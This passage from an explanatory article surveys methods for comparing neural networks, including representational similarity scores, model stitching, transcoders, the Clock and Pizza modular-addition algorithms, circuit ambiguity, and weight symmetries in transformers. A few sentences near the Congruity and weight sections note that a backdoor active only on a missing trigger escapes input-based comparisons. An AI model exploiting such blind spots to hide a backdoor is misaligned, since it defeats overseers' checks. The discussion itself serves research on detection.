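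In one experiment, researchers deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which the activations vary least. They counted a change as detectable once the measured difference exceeded the typical difference between two models trained with different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell positive from negative sentences had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Weighted CCA detected the change after 55 per cent, but it was too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a lower similarity score to the seventh layers of two BERT models than to the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

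Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score tracked functional differences across many networks. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a larger difference in activations always goes with a larger difference in accuracy and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Difference in accuracy | CKA | Weighted CCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier, across layers and seeds | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
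| Sentiment classifier, after deleting directions | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| HANS word-overlap examples, across fine-tuning seeds | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Antonym test, across pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Number test, across pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Corrupted photographs, across training seeds | 0.04 | not computed | 0.06 |

The HANS result is the strongest argument for looking at activations. The comparison used activations from McCoy's hundred models on ordinary sentences, not HANS sentences, but the scores still gave some indication of which models would differ on HANS. A mechanism that affects outputs only on unusual inputs can therefore leave traces in activations on ordinary ones.

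The last three rows are the challenge set, on which every score failed. The networks differed in accuracy on antonyms, numbers and corrupted photographs, but their activations on ordinary inputs showed little or no sign of these differences. Ding and colleagues suggest that the differences may have been too small, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for. Whatever the reason, a high similarity score on ordinary data is weak evidence that two networks will behave alike on other kinds of data.

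Later studies have not settled on a best similarity measure. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models and found that CKA and Procrustes agreed best with behaviour, while linear regression agreed only moderately. A newer benchmark, ReSi, covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses it to compare new measures with 24 existing ones, and describes the performance of similarity measures as very task-dependent.

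### Connecting one network to another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the first layers of network f and the last layers of network g, and connect them with a simple fitted map T, usually a linear map plus a constant:

stitched(x) = g_last( T( f_first(x) ) )

The weights of f and g stay fixed. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as g, the activations of f apparently contain what g needs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) found that image networks with the same architecture but different random starts can often be stitched with little loss of accuracy. CKA did not reliably predict how well the stitched networks performed.

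There are two ways to fit T. Task-loss matching adjusts T until the stitched network gives the right answers. Direct matching brings the mapped activations as close as possible to those g produces for the same inputs, without using the answers.

Balogh and Jelasity showed in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2025) that task-loss matching can be badly misleading. They stitched together layers from the same network, where a similarity measure should at least find each layer most similar to itself. Task-loss matching did so for 64 per cent of layers in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and 24 per cent in a small vision transformer. CKA and direct matching did so every time.

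In one ResNet-18, the researchers used a fitted map to feed the output of the last of eight blocks back in after the first block, and lost essentially no accuracy, even though these blocks do very different jobs. The last block's activations already group images by class, so the map probably only has to send each class to some set of activations that makes the remaining layers give the right label. Those activations need not resemble anything the network normally produces. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish normal activations from abnormal ones, and in most cases they separated the stitched activations from normal ones completely. The task-loss score was high because the fitted map gave the receiving layers out-of-distribution activations.

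Direct matching largely avoids this because it is designed to reproduce normal activations. When it gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the activations as normal. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests of Ding and colleagues on image classifiers, and direct matching reached rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. Procrustes, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, was inconsistent. Its correlations ranged from statistically insignificant to 0.99 in the test across layers and seeds.

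Direct matching was worse than CKA at finding corresponding layers in separately trained networks. Judged by the accuracy of the stitched network, direct matching found the right layer in 66 per cent of cases for ResNet-18 and 12 per cent for the transformer, compared with 96 and 35 per cent for CKA. Task-loss matching is still useful when it fails, because if even a map trained on the task loss cannot make the stitched network work, the two layers are probably not functionally similar.

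Stitching still depends on the chosen inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore adds artificial inputs that the first network represents the same way as ordinary ones, and reports that CKA on such inputs can differ considerably from the stitching result.

### When similar activations do guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with the same representation can have different functions, because the two groups define representational and functional similarity differently.

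| | Representations are similar if | Functions are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | the hidden activations give the same similarities between inputs | the whole networks turn inputs into outputs in the same way |
| Almudévar and Ortega | each layer's activations contain all the information about the input that the other's contain | each layer's activations contain all the information about the right answer that the other's contain |

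Under the second pair of definitions, two layers with the same information about the input also have the same information about the right answer, because the answer depends only on the input. The reverse does not hold, since two layers can both keep what the task requires but discard different irrelevant details.

The two definitions give different results for the impostor. Its hidden layer is identical to the original's, and an output layer can add the two activations to get the absolute value of x or subtract the second from the first to get x itself. Almudévar and Ortega would count the two layers as functionally similar for either task, because they consider the best possible output layer. Braun and colleagues look at the output layers the networks actually have, which compute different functions. The sufficiency result is therefore weaker than it sounds for someone who wants to know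 whether two networks behave alike.

"Usable" information is what a limited set of predictors, such as linear maps, can extract. Two layers may look different if only rotations are allowed, but equivalent if any linear map is allowed. Almudévar and Ortega also show that stitching has to work in both directions to establish equivalence, since one layer can contain all the information in another and more. Across 12,459 comparisons of layers in image classifiers, layers with nearly perfect representational similarity were almost always functionally similar, but many functionally similar layers had low representational similarity.

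### Reproducing activations by another route

Transcoders, the substitutes that researchers train to predict a layer's output from its input, are a direct test of whether matching activations means matching mechanisms. Olah's toy example shows in detail how they can differ. The list that he repeated in the training data was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the unit that the transcoder devoted to it has the form

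p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the unit adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes any positive result to the first three outputs. For p this gives 3 − 2 = 1, so one unit produces the correct outputs, while the original function needs three active neurons. Training rewards the transcoder for using few active units, so it favours this shortcut if p is common enough. The transcoder's ordinary units for those three numbers shifted so that they stay inactive on p.

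The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original function changes only the first output, but the transcoder's special unit raises all three. Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original's output and its Jacobian, a table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the toy example, this removed the special unit, although some of the other units remained slightly distorted.

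Olah also argues that the problem may be limited because each transcoder replaces only one step of a network. By analogy, two sorting procedures that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same procedure. Errors can still build up over many steps. Barez and colleagues describe replacement models built from cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers. Such a model can reproduce the original's activations exactly on a given prompt if it uses the original's attention patterns and added error corrections. When the transcoders' own reconstructions replace the activations completely, the model's most likely next token matches the original's on only about 50 per cent of prompts. The exact match therefore depends heavily on the corrections and does not show that the transcoder has found the original's mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders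 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related objection that judging a transcoder by whether its outputs match is only a behavioural test.

Jacobians provide information that activations alone do not. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured them for transcoders of Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders matched the original Jacobian less well than a small selection of the layer's own neurons did, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. But a Jacobian also describes a network only near the inputs used to compute it, so comparing Jacobians at inputs below 1000 would not reveal the neuron ReLU(x − 1000).

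## If two networks agree on every input, do they work the same way?

Every measure so far has depended on a sample of inputs, which may leave out the ones that matter. Some tasks avoid this problem because they have few enough possible inputs to test them all. In addition modulo 59, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. For example, 50 + 31 = 81, so the answer is 22. Clock arithmetic works the same way, with 12 in place of 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so testing every pair shows whether two networks always give the same answer.

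Two networks that agree on every input may still compute their answers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition and concluded that they learn at least two different algorithms. Other researchers have since disputed that the two algorithms are really different.

### Adding on a circle

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. The network represents the number a by the point

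E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

The whole number k determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. With k = 1 they are neighbours, as on a clock face, and with k = 17 they are 17 places apart. Trained networks usually use several circles at once, each with its own k.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar networks, adds the angles of the two points. The coordinates of the resulting point follow from two trigonometric identities:

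cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

This requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. A transformer can do so through attention, which multiplies information from each position by a weight that itself depends on the input. The network then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. This gives the logit

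Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm avoids multiplication. It takes the midpoint between the two points:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. The line lies at only half the angle that the network needs, and the midpoint may fall on either side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves both problems, and absolute values are enough to do this approximately, because for any angle t

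|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, as Olah's two-neuron network does, and combining more of them improves the approximation. In one network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons worked on a single circle. Comparing the result with each possible answer gives

Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

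The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is close to 1 if a and b are near each other on the circle and close to 0 if they are almost opposite. The following pairs all have the answer 22, and the logits are for a single circle with k = 1.

| Pair | Clock logit for 22 | Pizza logit for 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 and 31 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 55 and 26 | 1 | 0.03 |

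The factor is the same for all 59 possible answers, so it never changes which logit is largest. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, so the factor is never zero. Two networks that computed these formulas exactly would therefore agree on all 3,481 inputs.

Their logits would still differ, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 over all pairs and all possible answers. Whether the networks are functionally equivalent thus depends on whether "output" means the chosen answer or the logits behind it. Comparing the logits reveals the difference here, but it would not always do so. For example, the two ways of computing an absolute value give exactly the same number for every input.

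Trained networks only approximate these formulas, so a Pizza network that relied on one circle could easily get a pair like 55 and 26 wrong. Using several circles helps because a pair with a small factor on one circle can have a larger factor on another. Zhong and colleagues found circles with k = 17, 3 and 44 in one Pizza network, where the same pair has factors of 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right when they kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

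### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

The researchers used two diagnostics to compare a Pizza network that had constant attention with a network that had standard attention. Constant attention gives both positions the same weight for every input, which removes the easiest way for the network to multiply.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to E(a) and E(b) affect a logit in the same way. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two points, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the points, so moving either has the same effect and the cosine is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving E(a) depends on the position of E(b), and the cosine is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 99.37 per cent, almost exactly the 100 per cent expected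 of a Pizza. The standard-attention network scored 33.36 per cent, which rules out a pure Pizza but is also some way above the 0 per cent expected of a pure Clock.

Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the right answer and asks how much it varies among pairs with the same difference a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

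"Spread" here means standard deviation. In a pure Pizza, the difference between a and b completely determines this logit, so the ratio is 0. In a pure Clock, the logit doesn't vary, so the ratio is undefined. The logits of trained networks also vary for other reasons, and the ratio is close to 1 if the difference explains little of this variation. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard-attention network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard scores up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher scores as typical of the Clock.

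They then trained many networks with different mixtures of constant and standard attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended towards the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly standard attention tended towards the Clock. Wider networks needed more standard attention to produce a Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. After several attempts, they also obtained a Pizza in a very wide network with fully standard attention, so knowing the architecture is not enough to tell which algorithm a network has learned.

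Many networks did something else. Of the single-layer transformers that got every held-out pair right, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clear circles. The two diagnostics provide little information about the rest, because the researchers derived them from algorithms they had already worked out. No such diagnostics would exist for a task whose algorithms nobody has described.

### Are they really two algorithms?

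The first challenge came in May 2025, when McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention all carry out the same algorithm, if it is described abstractly enough. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both lists.

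The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up this way, but circles with different values of k do something similar. Each circle gives some answers higher scores than others, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. Suppose the right answer is 22 and the network uses the Clock formula on circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. The answer 22 scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 3, while 23 scores −0.24, 0.95 and −0.03, for a total of 0.69. On a single circle with k = 1, their scores would differ by only 0.006.

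McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections. It is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue. On this view, multiplying coordinates and taking midpoints are two implementations of one algorithm.

A second paper, from December 2025, goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that even the implementations are largely the same. They looked at the hidden neurons just before ReLU and grouped together all neurons that respond to the same circle. Their analysis assumes that each neuron computes

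N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. For each pair of numbers, a group of neurons produces a list of activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The 3,481 pairs then form a cloud of points, and a theorem gives its shape.

If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula becomes

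N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

Every neuron in the group then combines the same two numbers, the coordinates of the midpoint multiplied by 2. The cloud is a flat disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons combine the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These are the coordinates of a and b on two separate circles, and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of the two circles flattens the torus into the disc, so the researchers count both shapes as one family.

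The theorem also assumes that φ and ψ follow the same distribution, which is plausible because a + b equals b + a, and that they are not limited to a few fixed values. Under these assumptions, the Clock cannot occur. It would need neurons that receive cos w(a+b), which contains products of the coordinates of a and b, whereas N only adds a term for a to a term for b. The formula for N therefore already excludes the Clock, so the argument depends on whether neurons in trained networks follow that formula.

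There is fairly strong evidence that they mostly do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong's group. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group of neurons, which indicates a disc. A network without attention that received its two inputs side by side needed four dimensions, each with about 25 per cent of the variation, which indicates a torus.

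They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. The discrepancy was about 0.02 to 0.03 between constant and standard attention, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of these and the network with side-by-side inputs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

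Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. In gradient symmetricity, the discrepancy between the two kinds of attention was 0.77. That is more than half the discrepancy of 1.38 between two networks without attention, one that adds its inputs and one that takes them side by side. Those two networks lay at nearly opposite extremes. The discrepancy in distance irrelevance was only 0.21, and neither diagnostic separated the two kinds of attention in every case. They also report that some neurons in standard-attention networks contain an additional term that depends on a + b, the kind of term the Clock needs. Standard attention therefore seems to contribute some multiplication, even if the disc accounts for most of what the hidden neurons do.

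The verdict depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Constant and standard attention | Constant attention and side-by-side inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | same | same |
| How the right answer's logit depends on a − b | different on average, with much overlap | very different |
| Gradients for the two inputs | clearly different on average | very different |
| Shape of the hidden activations | disc in both | disc and torus |
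| Abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues | same | same |

Researchers could accept every entry in this table and still disagree about how many algorithms there are, because which differences matter depends on the purpose. The abstract description may be enough for understanding how these networks find the right answer in general, but someone who plans to shrink a network needs more detail. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, their Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while their Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

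### Many explanations for one network

The same ambiguity exists within a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, then searched systematically for explanations of how the networks do it. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates and a mapping from each gate to particular neurons. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

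The researchers followed two strategies that are common in interpretability. In the first, they started with the network, removed neurons and connections, checked whether the remaining circuit still gave the right answers, and then looked for a logic gate that matched the activations of each remaining neuron. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that held its intermediate results. To test a candidate, they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

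Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched the network for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid ways to assign gates to it, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 mappings to the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

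As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the strategy that starts from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 with the one that starts from algorithms. The counts for the larger networks are too low, because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity.

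How serious this is depends again on what counts as a difference. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. Someone who doesn't regard location as part of the mechanism would count many of the 45,000 explanations as the same. But the two XOR algorithms would still be different, and both passed every test in the same network.

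Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is right either, since it is hard to see why needing one extra neuron should rule out an explanation based on a completely different algorithm. A pragmatic view is that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

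It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in much larger networks should explain why it would.

Networks f and g could be exact copies of each other even if they have been explained with different algorithms, because both explanations may be valid for both networks. Finding the same algorithm in f and g is also weaker evidence that they work the same way than it seems, since each network may fit other algorithms that the other does not.

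### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva try to avoid this problem by comparing sets of networks instead of single explanations. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how the network works. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To measure the distance between two sets of implementations, they take the distance from each network in either set to the nearest network in the other, and use the largest of these distances.

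Comparing mechanisms only works if one first decides how detailed an interpretation has to be. Sun and Toneva prove that without such a restriction, any two networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent, so comparing their mechanisms is the same as comparing their outputs. One can always describe a network as a single step that turns the input into the output, and this description fits both networks equally well. One can also build a third network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs. Since the outputs are the same, averaging doesn't change them, and the combined network implements the interpretations of both.

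Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so the two researchers devised an algorithm, Congruity, that works with samples. To compare networks f and g, it repeats the following steps n times:

1. Generate two variants of f and two variants of g, changing only things that should not affect how each network does the task.
2. Run the variants on the chosen inputs and record their activations.
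3. Check whether the two variants of f are at least as similar to each other as a variant of f is to a variant of g. If so, add 1 to the total s.
4. Do the same for g, checking whether its two variants are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of f.

The similarity in steps 3 and 4 depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, in both directions. The final score is

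Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With n = 100, there are 200 checks. If f and g have the same interpretation, their variants should be mixed together, so each check is like tossing a coin. Then s is about 100 and Congruity is about 1. If variants of the same network are closer in 190 of the 200 checks, Congruity is 0.1, and if they are closer in all 200, it is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on the six hundred transformers from their list-checking task. The ones that sort and the ones that count can hardly be told apart by accuracy. Congruity was high between networks that use the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between networks that sort the list by different procedures, which corresponds to variants of the same network being closer than variants of different networks in about 79 per cent of checks. Between networks that sort and networks that count, it averaged 0.01, which corresponds to more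 than 99 per cent.

The intermediate score makes sense, because the sorting procedures share their first step and differ only in how they check the sorted list. One, for example, checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The networks also varied widely in size, from two to six layers, so Congruity was not simply measuring how similar their architectures were. However, the researchers had trained these networks to reproduce the intermediate steps of a known procedure, and ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will follow such steps.

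They then tested ordinary language models on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and a different one across the Pythia models. To generate variants, Sun and Toneva replaced the activations of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence with the names swapped. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

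This agrees with the earlier studies, but the low score could have other explanations. The two families also differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make their activations less similar even if they solved the task in the same way. Two of the smaller Pythia models were each unexpectedly similar to one GPT-2 model, and the researchers don't know why.

The same method can compare two tasks within one model. In GPT-2, Congruity between predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar largely determines what comes next, but not for articles or prepositions.

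Sun and Toneva also prove a general link between activations and interpretations. In simplified form, it is

distance between interpretations ≤ spread of the first set + spread of the second set + distance between activations + error terms

The "spread" of an interpretation is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. A vague interpretation has many different implementations, so its spread is large and similar activations guarantee very little. A more precise interpretation gives a stronger guarantee but fits fewer networks.

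In practice, using Congruity requires knowing which parts of a network one can change without affecting how it does the task. This is easier than finding a minimal circuit because one can test components individually, but mistakes carry over into the score. Both this step and the comparison of activations use a chosen set of inputs, which for the language models were 200 sentences. A head that activates only on a backdoor trigger would therefore count as irrelevant if the trigger were missing from those inputs.

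## Why does comparing raw weights mislead?

A backdoor does not show up in a test that doesn't include its trigger, but it has to be somewhere in the network's weights. Comparing weights also requires no test inputs, so nobody has to guess which inputs matter. The simplest method is matrix similarity, the cosine between the two networks' lists of weights.

The lists must have the same length, so this comparison works only for networks of the same shape. The cosine multiplies each weight in one network by the weight in the same position in the other, which assumes that weights in the same position have the same function. It also gives large weights more influence than small ones, which assumes that large weights affect the output more. Both assumptions can be badly wrong, even for networks with two or three hidden neurons.

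### The same function with different weights

A network that computes f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) can have two hidden neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an outgoing weight of 1. Its weights form the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which has Euclidean length 2. Swapping the neurons doesn't change f, but the vector becomes (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Only the outgoing weights match, so the dot product of the two vectors is 2 and their cosine similarity is 2/(2 · 2) = 0.5.

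Suppose we instead multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The products then add up to 12.1 and the new list has length 10.1, so the cosine is 12.1/(2 · 10.1) ≈ 0.60. Combining the two changes can bring the score close to zero, although every network in this table computes exactly f:

| Change to the network | Weights | Matrix similarity to the original |
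|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.50 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | (10, 0, 0, 1, 0.1, 1) | 0.60 |
| Both neurons rescaled by 10 | (10, 0, 0, 10, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.71 |
| Neurons swapped and both rescaled by 10 | (0, 10, 10, 0, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.007 |

Reordering neurons lowers the cosine similarity between weights more in wide layers. A random shuffle leaves one neuron in its original place on average, however many neurons there are. If the weights of different neurons are unrelated, the cosine similarity between a layer and its shuffled copy is roughly the fraction of neurons that stayed in place. For a layer with 11,008 hidden neurons, the width used in Llama 2 7B, that fraction is about 0.0001 on average.

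In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) took a fine-tuned version of each of four public language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and shuffled the hidden neurons in its feed-forward layers, which does not affect its outputs. The cosine similarity between its weight matrices and those of the base model fell by 0.93 to 0.99. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the shuffled version of Llama 2's chat model scored at most 0.007 against Llama 2. OpenLLaMA, which another group trained from scratch, scored 0.089. By this measure, Llama 2 is closer to an unrelated model than to a reordered copy of its own chat version.

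### Different functions with similar weights

Now take two networks, A and B, that both contain a pair of neurons with incoming weights (10, 10). One neuron of the pair has outgoing weight 1 and the other −1, so their contributions cancel for every input. A also has a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁), and B has one that computes ReLU(x₂). With the six incoming weights first and the three outgoing weights last, the lists are

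A: (10, 10, 10, 10, 1, 0, 1, −1, 1)

B: (10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1)

The products add up to 403, and the squared length of each list is 404. Matrix similarity is therefore 403/404, or about 0.998, but A returns ReLU(x₁) and B returns ReLU(x₂). For the input (5, −5), A gives 5 and B gives 0. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, then

E[ReLU(x₁) · ReLU(x₂)] = (1/√(2π))² = 1/(2π)

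E[ReLU(x₁)²] = E[ReLU(x₂)²] = 1/2

so the cosine of the outputs is (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32. Even this overstates the resemblance. The two outputs are statistically independent, and the cosine is above zero only because neither output is ever negative.

We can also make the functions exact opposites. If B's third neuron computes ReLU(x₁) with outgoing weight −1, the cosine of the outputs is −1, but the matrix similarity is still 402/404 ≈ 0.995.

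Trained networks are unlikely to contain pairs of neurons that cancel perfectly. But comparing raw weights misleads whenever large weights have little effect on the output, and transformers contain some weights that have no effect at all.

### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its feed-forward layers work like the small networks above. Each attention head multiplies a token's residual stream, x, by three matrices to get a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x). The dot product of one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the head passes to the first. The head then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds it to the first token's stream.

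In this table, P is a reordering, D multiplies each neuron by its own positive constant, A and B are any invertible matrices, and R is a rotation. Biases change along with their matrices.

| Change | New weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder feed-forward neurons | P W_in and W_out Pᵀ | every neuron applies the same function |
| Rescale feed-forward neurons | D W_in and W_out D⁻¹ | ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for positive c |
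| Change the basis of queries and keys | A W_Q and (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K | every query–key product stays the same |
| Change the basis of values | B W_V and W_O B⁻¹ | the product W_O W_V stays the same |
| Exchange two heads | all four matrices of one head trade places with the other's | the layer adds up the outputs of its heads |
| Rotate the residual stream | W Rᵀ for matrices that read it, R W for those that write to it | the rotations cancel, if the normalisation allows it |

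For queries and keys, the cancellation works as follows:

(A W_Q x)ᵀ ((A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ Aᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K y = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses only rotations for A and B, while the survey by Zhao and colleagues allows any invertible matrix. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads whose queries, keys and values each contain 64 numbers. If each head can use any two invertible 64 × 64 matrices, the weights can move in 2 · 144 · 4,096, or about 1.2 million, independent directions without changing the function.

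The coordinates can also be reordered. According to *Interfaces and Modules*, the coordinates of GPT-2 Small fall into 301 groups that can each be reordered independently: one for the residual stream, two for each head and one for each feed-forward layer. Multiplying together the number of possible orderings for each group gives a number with about 140,000 digits.

Some of these symmetries depend on the architecture. Rescaling works for ReLU but not for GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, because GELU(cz) differs from c · GELU(z). Many newer models have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two functions of the input:

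W_out (σ(G x) ⊙ U x)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. We must apply the same reordering to G and U. Since U x doesn't pass through an activation function, we can multiply each row of U by any nonzero constant and divide the matching column of W_out by the same constant. In attention, models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, as Llama does, allow only matrices A that commute with these rotations.

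The key biases in models like GPT-2 have no effect on the output. A key bias adds the same vector c to every key, which adds q · c to all the scores for a query q, and adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Key biases can therefore be arbitrarily large and different between models that behave identically, but they still count in a cosine similarity over all the weights. Two models with the same huge key biases would look almost identical by that measure, whatever their other weights were.

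Rotating the residual stream is harder because transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Root-mean-square normalisation, which Llama uses, divides the stream by its typical size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant:

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(average of the xᵢ²)

Rotating x does not change its length, so the division causes no problem. The constants in γ cause a problem unless they are all equal. Thakur and Khoury conclude that rotation changes the function computed by models with learned constants, and they know of no widely used model without such constants.

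This obstacle is easy to remove, however, because multiplying by γ and then by a matrix W is the same as multiplying by W with its columns rescaled. If the model does not reuse the matrices that follow γ elsewhere, one can move the constants into them, set γ to 1 everywhere and then rotate the stream freely. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so there the rotation must preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

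### Symmetries at particular weights or on particular data

The symmetries in the table hold for all weights of a given architecture, but others exist only at certain weights. In networks A and B, the incoming weights of the cancelling pair could be (3, −7) instead of (10, 10), as long as both neurons have the same incoming weights. In a simpler case from the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 0 always outputs 0, whether its bias is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one bias into the other.

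Researchers call these hidden symmetries. Tanh networks do not have them under certain known conditions, so reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Hidden symmetries are harder to predict in ReLU networks. In experiments that the survey describes, they became less common as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper.

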